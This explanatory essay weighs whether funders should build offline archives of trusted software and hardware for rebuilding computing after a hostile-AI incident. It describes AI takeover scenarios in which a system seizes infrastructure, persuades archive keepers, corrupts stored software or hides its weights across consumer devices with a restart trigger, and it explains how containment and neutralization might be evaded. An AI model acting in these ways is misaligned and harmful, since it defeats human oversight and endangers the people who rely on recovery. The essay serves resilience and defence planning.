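# Are offline archives of trusted software and hardware worth funding against a hostile AI?

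## What a pre-positioned computing archive is

A computing archive is a store of software, build tools and documentation that its owners keep offline so that people can rebuild computing after a disaster. Fuller versions also hold tested hardware. Companies already keep offline backups against ransomware, and preservation projects store open-source code for later generations. Some people who worry about advanced AI want similar archives for recovering from an attack by a hostile AI, which here means a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) that acts against human control, whatever its capability. They argue that if such a system had compromised most of the computers in use, society could rebuild safely only from machines and programs it had never touched, and someone would have to set those aside beforehand. Whether donors or governments should fund such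 an archive depends on what it contains and the circumstances in which people would open it.

The proposal starts from an old problem in computer security. An administrator repairs a machine with other software, such as a scanner that looks for damage, an installer that restores the operating system, and a compiler that translates the source code people write into the binary code a processor runs. An attacker who has had deep access to the machine may have altered those tools too.

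Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, gave the classic demonstration in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He described changing a compiler so that, whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it added a second password that he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he also made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source. He compiled this version, installed it and deleted the changes from the source. Every new compiler that the installed one produced from the clean source still carried the back door. Thompson added that he could have tampered with an assembler, a loader or hardware microcode instead, and that such bugs become harder to find the lower the level of the program.

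A note on an annotated copy of Thompson's lecture points to a countermeasure in a later doctoral dissertation, so the trick can be detected. But checking a suspect compiler requires a tool from outside the attacker's reach.

In *Essential Clean-Slate Cyber Recovery Assessment for Time-Critical Processing*, written for the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, Bodeau, Britton and colleagues (2022) treat the same difficulty as a planning problem for large organisations. They use the term "extreme integrity event" for an attack that destroys a system or leaves no part of it that its owners can presume trustworthy. A standby system that mirrors the main one does not help, because the owners must assume it is in the same state. The owners then have to start from "bare metal", meaning wiped or new machines, and load them from a gold copy, a reference copy of programs and settings ideally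 kept in secure storage with no network connection.

A computing archive would be something like a gold copy for a whole society, but recovery would be harder at that scale. A company rebuilding after ransomware can buy new servers, call its suppliers and download patches from vendors whose own systems still work. If the compromise had also reached the vendors, much of that help would be unavailable.

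Software or hardware is known-good when someone holds evidence that nobody has tampered with it. The evidence might be a record of who built it and from what, a digital fingerprint that matches copies elsewhere, or proof that it went into storage before the attacker existed. Known-good software and hardware can still have exploitable flaws, and stored material can decay or be contaminated before it is stored. *Known-good Snapshot*, an entry in NHIMG's trade glossary, adds that a trusted copy is useful only if people authenticate and test the restoration process, since recovery can otherwise bring back the original fault.

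A pre-positioned archive is in place before the disaster, where people can reach it without the systems that the disaster disables. A copy on a cloud server in a remote and peaceful country may not qualify, because the server could survive but be unreachable if access depends on cables, login services and data centres on other continents.

### Three tiers of archive

Archives fall into three tiers according to how much of the rebuilding they leave to their users. A tier-one archive consists of stored code and documents. Its users must bring a computer they trust and work out for themselves how to turn the code into running programs. A tier-two archive adds build tools, spare computers tested with those tools, and instructions for getting from a switched-off machine to one that can compile its own software. A tier-three archive is a staffed facility with its own power supply, where people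 periodically rehearse the rebuilding and correct what goes wrong.

The tiers differ in how much of a recovery they prepare people for. Bodeau and colleagues divide a recovery into four steps. People must diagnose the state of the system, assemble everything they need, restore essential functions to a minimum level, and then return to full service. Stored code supplies part of what they have to assemble, and a kit supplies most of it for a few machines. Neither gives anyone practice at restoring components, which must be done in the right order because they depend on one another. The MITRE framework therefore covers staff, written procedures and exercises as well as technology. Bodeau and colleagues expect that one of the main benefits of an assessment will be finding out that different parts of an organisation hold inconsistent assumptions about priorities, staffing and how long each task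 takes. Their report gives good reason to think that rehearsal helps, but it is a method of assessment with no data on how often rebuilds succeed, so it doesn't show how much rehearsal helps.

*Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe*, a forum post whose author calls it a shallow dive, proposes much the same stages for a different purpose. It aims to protect research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The plan begins with data stored on paper, film or glass. Next come "alignment backup kits", which people around the world would keep in secure places in return for small grants. The last stage is havens, stocked and partly populated in advance, where researchers could continue their work after a nuclear war or a severe pandemic. Because the aim is to save knowledge, it doesn't matter if a rescued paper is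 read on a computer with a back door, whereas a computing archive is meant to provide computers without one.

### The Arctic Code Vault and the EA Archive

The Arctic Code Vault belongs to GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software. GitHub took a snapshot of every active public repository (a project's folder of code) on 2 February 2020. Its partner Piql, a Norwegian preservation firm, wrote about 21 terabytes of data to 186 reels of archival film, which reached a decommissioned coal mine on Svalbard on 8 July that year (GitHub, 2020). The reels are stored in a chamber 250 metres deep in the permafrost, and GitHub wants the film to last a thousand years.

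The selection rules, listed on GitHub's *Arctic Code Vault* page, were broad. A repository qualified if anyone had changed it in about the eleven weeks before the snapshot, if it had at least one star (a user's mark of interest) and a change within the past year, or if it had at least 250 stars. GitHub kept the current state of each project's default branch and left out binary files larger than 100 kilobytes, except in projects with at least 250 stars. The archive therefore holds a lot of source code, including that of the Linux and Android operating systems according to Arctic World Archive's *Guarding Open Source Code for Eternity*, but probably few ready-to-run programs.

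The code is also hard to extract. GitHub compressed most of it and stored it as QR codes. Every reel carries a readable guide in five languages. In a passage of the guide quoted in IFLScience's *An Apocalypse-Proof Arctic Vault Has Just Received 21 Trillion Bytes Of Code*, GitHub says that decoding the data will take considerable computation, and that doing it without computers is possible in theory but would be very tedious. In practice, people with no computer they trusted would therefore need one before they could extract the software.

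For readers with inferior computers or none, GitHub assembled the Tech Tree, a collection of mostly existing works, mostly in plain readable form, on programming, networking, microprocessors, semiconductors and even pre-industrial technology. The company said in 2020 that it might help those who inherit the archive to recreate computers. The Tech Tree went into the mine about two years after the code, along with the text of Wikipedia in five languages and a copy of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. GitHub's post on the finished vault, *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed*, reports 188 reels. It says that people might suddenly need a program that has otherwise vanished, but that the archive's value could plausibly be mostly historical.

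The vault is an unusually good tier-one archive, because its film dates from 2020, before the AI systems that cause concern today, and nobody can alter it over a network. But it lacks nearly everything in the second tier that would be needed to rebuild trusted computing. GitHub lists no spare computers among the contents, no equipment for reading the film and no set of build tools that anyone has tested together. It also chose projects by activity and popularity, which are weak evidence that their code was sound. Svalbard is hard to reach in a crisis, although GitHub has put reels of selected projects in three libraries on three continents. The code is also ageing. The Long Now Foundation's *Long Now Partners with GitHub on its Long-Term Archive Program* gives a planned interval of five years or more between updates of the cold-storage copies, and the deposit that GitHub describes is still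 the one from February 2020.

The EA Archive is a much smaller volunteer project from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. It collects the movement's writings so that a similar movement could survive or re-emerge after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war. Volunteers download the collection to their own computers or flash drives. The core file is about 2 gigabytes, and the full set, which includes a folder of general material for life after a collapse, is up to 51 gigabytes. The organiser particularly wants copies away from likely targets, in places such as New Zealand, Iceland and rural areas anywhere.

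This archive also sits at tier one, and near the bottom of it for present purposes, because it holds mainly essays and web pages. It has no tested compiler or spare machine for someone rebuilding computers. Many copies are presumably on laptops in everyday use, within reach of the attacker that a computing archive has to exclude. Its main strength is that the copies are dispersed, so an adversary would struggle to find and alter them all. People who compared their copies might also notice a change in one, a check that a single vault cannot provide.

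### Three situations in which someone might open one

An archive's usefulness depends on who controls the surrounding computers at the time. The 2026 International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as when general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its emergency response scheme on the distinction between those two cases. If regaining control is impossible, a response plan is pointless and only earlier preparation could have helped. If it is extremely costly, the response has two steps. Containment stops the AI from operating freely by cutting off what it depends on, such as data centres, networks or electricity. Threat neutralization then removes what is left of the AI before anyone lifts those restrictions.

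*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) instead grades loss of control by severity and persistence, from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict". Either scheme helps in judging how grave an incident is. Timing matters more for an archive, because a single incident can begin with the AI in charge and end with people back in charge, and the same archive would be worth very different amounts at those two points.

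In the first situation, the AI is active and in control. This includes the cases in which people never recover and the early phase of those in which they eventually do. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* points out that containment may not work if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger.

In the second, people have regained control but remnants may persist. Gruetzemacher gives the example of an AI that splits its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, across many consumer devices and leaves a small program to monitor the news and restart the AI when reports indicate that restrictions are easing. In a less dramatic case, a rogue agent might spread malware through previously unknown flaws before its operators shut it down. Every machine it could have reached would remain suspect after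 the shutdown.

In the third group, a cyberattack, solar storm or other disaster has put computers out of action, and no hostile AI is involved. This group includes attacks that people direct, even if they use AI tools. The damage varies within the group, since a cyberattack corrupts software but may leave the hardware sound, while a solar storm threatens the power supply and doesn't affect whether a program is trustworthy.

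### The decision rule

A funder has to bring these situations together in one judgement. Each contributes the product of three quantities: the probability *p* that it arises during the archive's lifetime, the chance *q* that the archive then survives, is clean and is in a state people can use, and the added value *b*. Added value is the loss that the archive prevents beyond what existing backups and ordinary repair would have prevented. Numbering the situations in the order above, the value *V* of the archive is

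*V* = *p*₁*q*₁*b*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂*b*₂ + *p*₃*q*₃*b*₃

Let *C* be the full cost of the archive, including upkeep, and *A* the value that the same money would produce in its best alternative use. With *V*, *C* and *A* in the same unit, the archive is worth funding if *V* > *C* and *V* > *A*. The second condition is needed because a project can be worth more than it costs and still be worth less than the best alternative.

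Because the terms multiply, an archive whose *q* is close to zero is worth little even if *b* is very large. This matters because arguments about AI catastrophe tend to focus on the size of the loss. *q* combines the chances that the archive survives, that it is clean, and that somebody can reach it, power it and make it work, where each chance depends on the ones before it. A film vault may be very likely to survive but hard to use. These chances also change with the situation, so a funder needs a separate estimate of *q* for each of the three situations.

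The definition of *b* is just as strict. If a hospital network would have recovered in a week from its own offline backups, an archive that could also have restored it in a week has prevented no loss, however severe the attack. When an incident passes from AI control to human control, the loss an archive averts should be counted only once. The formula favours the archive in one respect, because it counts a contaminated archive as worthless when restoring from one could make matters worse.

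The rule applies to each tier separately and to the steps between them. Spare computers and rehearsals raise *q*, but they also raise *C*. A funder who is satisfied that stored code is worth having still needs to ask whether a tested kit adds enough to justify the extra expense, and then whether the staff and the generator do too.

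## The argument that an archive is useless while the AI is active

People propose computing archives largely because they fear that an AI could take over most of the world's computers. But an AI able to do that might also be able to make any archive worthless. This objection concerns the situation in which a hostile AI is active and in control, and it has four premises:

1. An AI that has taken control keeps it.
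2. It can find the archive and destroy or corrupt it.
3. Rebuilding needs power, chips, factories and networks, and the AI controls them.
4. The AI will attack whatever people manage to rebuild.

If this argument is right, the archive is worth nothing in the disaster that prompted people to build it. Either *q*₁ or *b*₁ in the decision rule would then be close to zero, so the first term would be negligible however large the loss from an AI takeover.

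While the AI keeps control, an archive is useless if the AI destroys it, if survivors have no power or parts, or if the AI wrecks what they rebuild. Any one of these is enough, so anyone who hopes to use an archive under the AI's rule has to show that none of them would happen. The case for an archive that stays shut until the AI has gone is easier to make, because it requires only that the AI eventually loses control and that the archive is still intact when it does.

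### The case for futility

The best-known statement of the pessimistic view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement to the book, they write that if people rush into building smarter-than-human AI, the likeliest outcome is that it consumes the Earth for resources and wipes out humanity in the process. They say the title doesn't express complete certainty, and compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save him. If they are right, the design of an archive hardly matters, because nobody would be left to open it.

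A survey asked David Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal's Mila lab, how individuals and societies could become more resilient to AI. He replied that AI is set to surpass human intelligence in every area in roughly five years unless people change course, and that complete disempowerment and extinction could be more likely than not. He puts an international ban on more powerful AI first because all other efforts at resilience "are meaningless if humanity goes extinct".

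Krueger's remark about resilience is conditional. An archive is certainly worthless if everyone dies, but he offers a judgement, not a calculation, of how often a hostile AI would lead to that. He also thinks that people could lose control gradually, without a sudden attack. That would make an archive harder to use, because its keepers might never recognise that the time had come to open it.

### Whether a takeover would leave survivors

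In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters debated the chances of global catastrophes. One participant said that perhaps the most common argument made there against extinction by AI was the difficulty of killing nearly everyone. *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article on AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site run by specialists and volunteers, quotes this participant and discusses the argument. Some populations are so remote that they could survive a nuclear or biological attack. An AI might not bother to hunt them down, because they would pose no threat, "at least as long as they didn't start rebuilding human civilization".

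That proviso is a problem for a computing archive, because the archive's whole purpose is rebuilding, and survivors might be safe only as long as they left it buried.

AISafety.info doubts that survivors would be safe even then. A superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) with uncontested control could expand its industry exponentially. Nuclear explosions have a limited radius and pandemics run into immunity, but an industrial civilisation can keep growing until it runs short of matter and energy. The AI might cover the land with data centres and power plants, heat the surface with their waste heat, or capture the sunlight. These side effects would kill the survivors even if the AI never targeted them.

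The site lists the assumptions behind this conclusion. People could survive if nobody builds a superintelligence, if they align it or control it, if they stop its attempted takeover partway, or perhaps if it ends up caring about them slightly. An archive would matter most if people stopped a takeover partway, and might add almost nothing if the AI spared people because it cared a little. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that keeping humanity alive would take only a small fraction of a sufficiently dominant AI's resources, and that training on human writing might give it just enough regard for people to do so. The survivors would have no say over the future, and could presumably run only the computers the AI allowed.

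In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an indifferent AI would not leave people alone, because a humanity that had just built one superintelligence could build another. He thinks killing people would be easier than monitoring them closely enough to prevent that. A buried box of small computers could not train a rival superintelligence, but it would be a step in that direction, and an AI that reasoned as Soares expects would have little reason to tolerate it. A commenter on the post thought a takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but put the chance nearer 50% than 99%.

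Others hope that the AI would have some use for people. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* gives the example of bees, which people could eradicate but protect because they pollinate crops. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* argues against a version of this hope based on comparative advantage, the economic principle that two countries gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. The essay points out that this principle does not guarantee that horses will escape the glue factory once cars arrive. The bee example has the same weakness, because being useful would protect people only while the AI needed something from them.

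An archive's value depends on more than how many people survive. It would be worthless if nobody survived, but also if a billion people survived under an AI that destroyed every computer they built. The survivors would need a period in which the AI could not, or would not, interfere.

### What physical limits rule out

Some researchers at RAND argue that even a superintelligence would face obstacles that people could exploit. Geist and Moon's *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, which RAND published in 2025, proposes a preliminary framework for identifying fundamental limits on such systems. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards* looks to limits from the theory of computation, information theory and the difficulty of manipulating the physical world. They hypothesize that engineers could use these limits to build safeguards that would deny, delay or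 expose an attack, although none would be perfect.

In an example illustrating the argument, two people, Alice and Bob, exchange a message while an AI called AIvan tries to intercept it. AIvan gains more and more ability, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, and Alice and Bob add a layer of defense each time. They move their keys offline, shield their equipment so that it leaks no radio signals, and adopt encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a truly random key that is as long as the message and used only once.

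The pad is an example of a hard limit. The message *m* and the key *k* are strings of bits of equal length. The sender transmits *c* = *m* ⊕ *k*, where ⊕ means adding the strings bit by bit without carrying. For any other message *m*′ of that length, exactly one key, *c* ⊕ *m*′, would have produced the same *c*, and every key was equally likely. Hence *P*(*m* | *c*) = *P*(*m*), so AIvan learns nothing about the content by intercepting *c*, however intelligent it is.

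AIvan could still get the key from Alice, or from the drawer where she keeps it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues more generally that a sufficiently intelligent AI is less likely to break such limits than to invalidate the assumptions behind them in unforeseen ways. Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that an AI would try to work through people, but answer that persuasion may fail or expose the attacker, and that defenders can require several people to act together.

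Human attackers have already got past several of these safeguards. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, reached machines with no internet connection. An attacker who persuades the person holding a key gets past both the shielding and the cipher. Testing safeguards thoroughly and repeatedly could take years, and a rapidly improving AI might not allow that much time. A whole society also has far more to protect than one message, including reactors, water supplies and weapons. An AI that developed new weapons could ignore the cryptography. Hardening the world might still work against weaker adversaries, and if it did, it would work regardless of who built the AI.

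Yudkowsky and Soares accept that intelligence has physical limits but think people are nowhere near them. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?* they note that a transistor can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if matching one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in a row, a machine could think about 10,000 times faster than a person. They add that a modest edge in technology or planning has often decided conflicts between human groups, as it did for the Spanish conquistadors.

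There may also be limits on what an AI can learn. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that extra reasoning brings diminishing returns in practical matters because reliable information is scarce. Gathering more takes instruments, satellites and the joint work of many people, which the paper says no independent AI could manage alone. It also cites evidence that AI agents still do significantly worse than people on open-ended research questions. But that evidence is about present systems, and an AI with its own robots and sensors could gather more information itself. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* describes another limit, chaos, in which tiny uncertainties grow into large ones. Chaos can occur in neurons and may make some human behaviour unpredictable. This offers an archive little protection, because an AI that can destroy the vault's entrance doesn't need to predict what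 the keepers will do.

These limits weaken the premise that an AI keeps whatever control it gains, because an AI that runs short of energy, equipment or time could lose it. But the RAND argument doesn't show that people could make this happen. Vermeer (2025) concludes in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has spread around the world. He also considers that the AI might restore itself from its own backups, so archives could help the AI as well as people.

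### Power, chips and factories

Physical limits matter more for the premise that the AI controls everything needed to rebuild, because the AI depends on much the same things. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, an economy run by robots would need fabrication plants to make its chips, and those plants need refined silicon and a range of machine tools. It would also need parts and materials for the robots, as well as energy, roads and bridges for the whole system. People currently operate nearly all of this, so an AI that harmed them too soon would cut off its own supplies.

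In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, calls an AI self-sufficient once it needs no human labour of any kind to keep growing. Such a system would include factories, mines, chip plants and the robots to run them, and would carry on even if a plague killed everyone. Vermeer similarly assumes that an existentially threatening AI could function without human maintainers.

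How long the AI would remain dependent on people is uncertain. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a phase in which AI directs human workers, followed by one in which robot factories run themselves. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, and the paper tentatively estimates that self-replicating robots could double in about a year with current physical technology. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses American government figures on what each industry buys from the others to estimate that the physical output of a fully automated economy would also double in about a year. Ten doublings, which is roughly a thousandfold increase, would take sixty years at the recent rate and ten at the faster one. An AI might turn on people before its factories were finished, since existing chips and fuel would last a while and it would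 only need to be confident of replacing them later.

People with an archive, however, can store parts in advance. A tier-two kit with spare computers and solar panels needs no chip factory or power grid when someone first opens it. The stock then shrinks as machines fail. If 5% failed each year, half would be gone in thirteen or fourteen years. Fifty small computers could keep a clinic's records or support a local radio network, but they could not run a national payment system or make a processor. The premise is therefore false for a few local uses, but it is true for rebuilding a computing industry and for any tier-one archive, which holds no equipment.

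### Finding, destroying or corrupting the archive

A donor-funded archive is hard to keep secret. GitHub has published the location of its vault, the depth of the chamber and the contents of the reels. Even a discreet project would normally leave a grant page, equipment orders, delivery records and many emails on systems that a hostile AI might be able to read. An archive also needs some publicity, because people can't use one they have never heard of. At most, a funder could realistically announce the kits and describe their contents while keeping their locations off every networked device.

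The keepers could protect a location further with a shared-secret scheme, one of the measures that Vermeer and Heitzenrater recommend against persuasion. The scheme divides the secret among several people so that any group below a set size learns nothing. Requiring more keepers makes the location harder for the AI to obtain, but also harder for people to recover. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are five keepers, that an AI has a 50% chance of persuading each one, and that each has an 80% chance of being alive and reachable after the disaster. If all five are needed to recover the location, the AI gets it about 3% of the time, but people can recover it only 33% of the time. If any three are enough, people succeed 94% of the time and the AI 50%. These figures overstate the scheme's protection because they treat the keepers as independent, when an argument that persuades one may well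 persuade the rest.

Dispersal works in much the same way. If an AI finds each of *n* kits independently with probability *f*, at least one survives with probability 1 − *f*ⁿ. With twenty kits that each have a 90% chance of discovery, at least one would survive about 88% of the time. But somebody usually keeps a list of every location. If the AI has a probability *L* of obtaining that list, the chance that at least one kit survives falls to (1 − *L*)(1 − *f*ⁿ), so when *L* is one half, extra kits cannot raise it above 50%. Volunteers for the EA Archive make their own copies, which requires no such list, but an attacker could reach any copy on a connected laptop without knowing its location.

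Software alone cannot alter film in a mine or a disk in a sealed box, so an AI that knows where a kit is would still need a robot, a weapon or a willing person to get at it. It could more easily corrupt the contents before they are stored or during an update. To detect later changes, keepers can record a fingerprint of each file, a short number computed from its contents, and check that it still matches. With a well-designed 256-bit fingerprint, finding a different file that matches by trial and error would take around 10⁷⁷ attempts, far beyond any computer that people know how to build. Unlike the one-time pad, this method is secure only if no mathematical shortcut exists, which nobody has proved. The keepers would also need a trustworthy computer for the comparison, and a matching fingerprint does not show that the original software was free of flaws.

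### Attacks on what people rebuild

The argument assumes that the AI would attack again, but how likely that is depends on how people use the rebuilt machines. A distant attacker has almost no way into a computer that has no network connection and receives no files from outside, but such a computer is also much less useful to its owners. Connecting two towns by radio would make the machines far more valuable, but it would also reveal to any listener that they exist and roughly where they are. Another attack therefore becomes more likely as the rebuilding succeeds. A plan to restore ordinary computing while a capable AI is still listening probably can't avoid one, though a plan to run a few isolated machines might.

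Machdyne, which sells hardware for what it calls survival computing, thinks people should build such things anyway. In *Superalignment is a Fool's Errand*, it argues that nobody can permanently contain something smarter than people, and that a malevolent superintelligence is inevitable. It proposes a technological ecosystem outside the AI's reach that people could use to fight back or rebuild. This would rely on simple systems and fewer machines that nobody is willing to unplug. Machdyne concedes that an AI might find a way in even after careful audits. The company has itself used AI to help debug protocol implementations and to make advertising images that later influenced its designs.

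The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, although that doesn't make it wrong. The essay never explains how the ecosystem would survive an adversary as powerful as the one it predicts, and this is its main weakness. It also gives malevolence a 50% chance because people can't foresee how a superintelligence will behave, but that uncertainty doesn't make the two outcomes equally likely. Machdyne is more persuasive when it says that the ecosystem could be useful in other disasters even if AI turns out to be mostly harmless, since an archive built for those disasters wouldn't have to outlast a superintelligence.

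### One buried kit and three adversaries

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "AI", which covers adversaries of very different power. Suppose a tier-two archive is buried two metres under a field. It consists of twenty small computers, a solar panel, a radio, tested build tools and printed instructions. The funder's website describes the kit, but no networked device has ever held the archive's location. How well the premises hold depends on whether the adversary is (a) many modest agents that copy themselves, (b) a capable AI embedded in the world's networks but without robots, or (c) a superintelligence with its own industry.

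| Premise | (a) Modest agents | (b) Networked AI, no robots | (c) Superintelligence with industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps control | Fails | Uncertain while it depends on people | Holds |
| It can find and destroy or corrupt the kit | Fails | Fails unless someone reveals the location and helps | Holds |
| It controls what rebuilding needs | Fails | Fails for the kit, may hold for industry | Holds |
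| It attacks whatever people rebuild | Holds for connected machines | Holds for connected machines | Holds |

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise with an adversary resembling (a). In four sessions, participants played senior American security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Suppose that each agent is about as able as a good human hacker, and that together they infect servers faster than administrators can clean them. They can cause immense disruption, but they don't govern anything, and people still run the power stations and chip plants. The first premise to fail is therefore that the AI keeps control. The kit would almost certainly survive, but it might be unnecessary, because many vendors and offline backups would survive too, and ordinary repair would then restore most systems.

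The adversary in (b) is much more dangerous than its lack of a body suggests. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* compares it to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?* that such an AI could seize robots that companies had already built, or might need only a couple of human assistants with access to a biological laboratory. If it can recruit people for that, it can also recruit someone to dig up the kit. But it would still have to learn where the kit is buried, so the premise that the AI can find and destroy it fails most clearly here. The kit also has a solar panel, so it doesn't need power from the grid.

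In (b) the kit might be useful while the AI was active. People trying to shut the AI down would need machines it couldn't read, to draw up plans and to generate one-time pads like Alice and Bob's. It is uncertain whether they could win. If the AI killed its human maintainers too early, its own hardware would eventually fail, leaving any survivors with broken computers and no working adversary. An AI that waited would keep the maintainers alive until it had built robots to replace them, and by then it would be the adversary in (c).

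All four premises hold against (c), a superintelligence with its own mines, factories and robots. It could survey the field where the kit is buried, or build on it. The one-time pad would not protect the metal box, because it only protects messages. Better design would not help, because a deeper hole or a hundred more kits would give the AI only a little more to do. If the AI left the field alone out of indifference or mild goodwill, the kit would last only until somebody used it for something the AI disliked.

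The futility argument therefore holds for (c), and it lowers the archive's overall value in proportion to how likely (c) is. Let *h* be the probability that an AI in control is of kind (c), and *w* the average worth of the archive against the other two kinds. The first term of the decision rule is then *p*₁(1 − *h*)*w*, which is half of *p*₁*w* if *h* is 0.5 and a tenth of it if *h* is 0.9. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably put *h* close to one, which makes the term almost zero. Someone who expects the first serious incidents to involve clumsier systems would put *h* much lower, and there is no reliable way to measure it.

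Lowering *h* doesn't by itself make the archive valuable, because *w* may be small. Against modest agents, the archive adds little to ordinary repair. It would add most against an AI strong enough to ruin ordinary backups but too weak to reach an archive buried in a field. How long an AI would stay in that range depends on how soon it could replace the people who maintain it, which might not be long if the number of robots really can double every year.

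## What an archive adds when people regain control

An archive that people couldn't use under a hostile AI might still help them after they had beaten it. It could do so in disasters where the AI can compromise computing widely but can't prevent recovery. In milder disasters, companies and governments can repair the damage from their own backups, and in worse ones nobody can repair anything. Of the three adversaries compared earlier, the networked AI without robots fits this range best, though a large enough swarm of modest agents could cause a disaster at the mild end of it.

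Both edges can move. Better ordinary backups raise the lower edge, because organisations can then recover from worse attacks by themselves. Getting better at cutting off an AI raises the upper edge. An archive is therefore more useful if people can stop a hostile AI but have neglected their backups.

### From containment to recovery

The band overlaps with the incidents that Gruetzemacher calls extremely costly, but it is narrower. He divides those incidents into adversarial ones, in which an AI deliberately undermines human control, and accidental ones, in which people lose control without an enemy. For instance, automated agents might interact too fast for anyone to intervene. An archive adds little after an accidental incident, because nobody has tampered with the software and disabling whatever lets the agents coordinate may be enough to end the incident.

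The two kinds also call for different responses. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs that operators can reset quickly, like those that halt trading in a falling stock market. Against an adversary, he recommends that officials escalate, imposing harsher measures step by step and keeping each in force until they have verified that the threat is gone. Escalation could keep systems off for much longer, so it is more likely to leave people needing to rebuild.

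He then sorts both kinds into three classes by how much infrastructure the authorities must restrict. He doesn't mention computing archives in this scheme, so the last column here is an inference from it.

| Class | What the authorities shut down | What an archive could add |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Little, since suppliers and backups elsewhere still work |
| 1 | Cloud regions, parts of the network, autonomous robots | Software for places cut off from their suppliers, and clean machines for examining suspect ones |
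| 2 | Power and production over wide areas | A few working computers, if they have their own electricity |

Gruetzemacher suggests that authorities should use a class of measures only when the damage from the incident is about as great as the damage the measures would do. A Class 2 shutdown would probably disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people, so he would reserve it for cases in which humanity was about to be completely disempowered.

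He also expects a sudden jump between Class 0 and Class 1. An incident that has spread beyond one data centre probably involves many copies of an AI or many agents working together, so closing two or three more data centres would rarely be enough. If he is right, the need for an archive would also arise suddenly, and a funder couldn't count on a series of moderate incidents to show whether the kits were of the right kind or number.

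Among adversarial incidents, an archive is best suited to a swarm of self-copying agents, much like the modest agents compared earlier. Such a swarm is hard to eradicate because it has spread across cloud servers and household devices. When a capable AI has just escaped and has not yet spread, people could still catch it, but only for a short time, and a store of old software doesn't help them act faster.

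An archive's computers would probably first be useful during threat neutralization, when people search for dormant remnants of the AI before reconnecting anything. Examining a suspect machine requires tools that the AI never touched, as Thompson's compiler illustrated. Gruetzemacher proposes restarting systems in a diagnostic "safe mode" and suggests that AI data centres may need special bootable versions of it. A safe-mode disk is useful only if the AI had no chance to alter it, so a tier-two archive would be a sensible place to keep one.

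The keepers would have to ration their machines. A computer that joins a suspect network is no longer known-good, and an archive that sends out everything on the first day has nothing left if the AI comes back. Some kits should stay sealed until the search for remnants of the AI is over. But Gruetzemacher's framework leaves out detection and verification, so the keepers can't use it to tell when the search is over.

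Recovery comes last, and he would judge it by more than speed. He regards a recovery that concentrates power as inadequate. Whoever owned the only trusted computers would have a good deal of power, which is a reason to give the kits to several independent owners.

### Replacing what nobody can trust

Cleaning a machine leaves some doubt about whether the cleaning worked. Gruetzemacher considers two ways to remove that doubt. One is to keep some containment in place indefinitely, for example by restoring power but leaving networks and household devices disconnected. The other is to replace the network and computing infrastructure, which he thinks would make people nearly certain that the threat was gone. He doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage had approached an existential scale. He expects people to be strongly tempted to switch the old systems back on, because a surviving AI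 would probably stay hidden.

An archive could make it cheaper to replace systems instead of cleaning them. Let *r* be the probability that remnants survive ordinary cleaning, *D* the damage if they do, and *K* the extra cost of replacement over cleaning. If replacement removes the risk entirely, it is worthwhile when *rD* > *K*. With an archive that reduces the extra cost by *s*, it is worthwhile when *rD* > *K* − *s*.

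If people would replace their systems anyway, the archive saves them *s*. If they replace them only because of the archive, they gain *rD* − (*K* − *s*), which is less than *s* because *rD* is less than *K*. The archive is therefore worth at most *s* here to people who judge the risk correctly.

The archive could add far more if leaders would otherwise underestimate the risk. Suppose, with invented figures in billions of dollars, that the expected loss *rD* is 300, the replacement cost *K* is 100 and the archive's saving *s* is 10, and that leaders refuse to spend more than 95 on a threat they can no longer see. Without the archive, they replace nothing and face the expected loss of 300. With it, they pay 90, so a saving of 10 produces a gain of 210. Gruetzemacher's doubt suggests that leaders might well be this reluctant. But the archive makes this difference only because the replacement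 cost was already close to what they would pay. If they refused to spend more than 50, it would change nothing.

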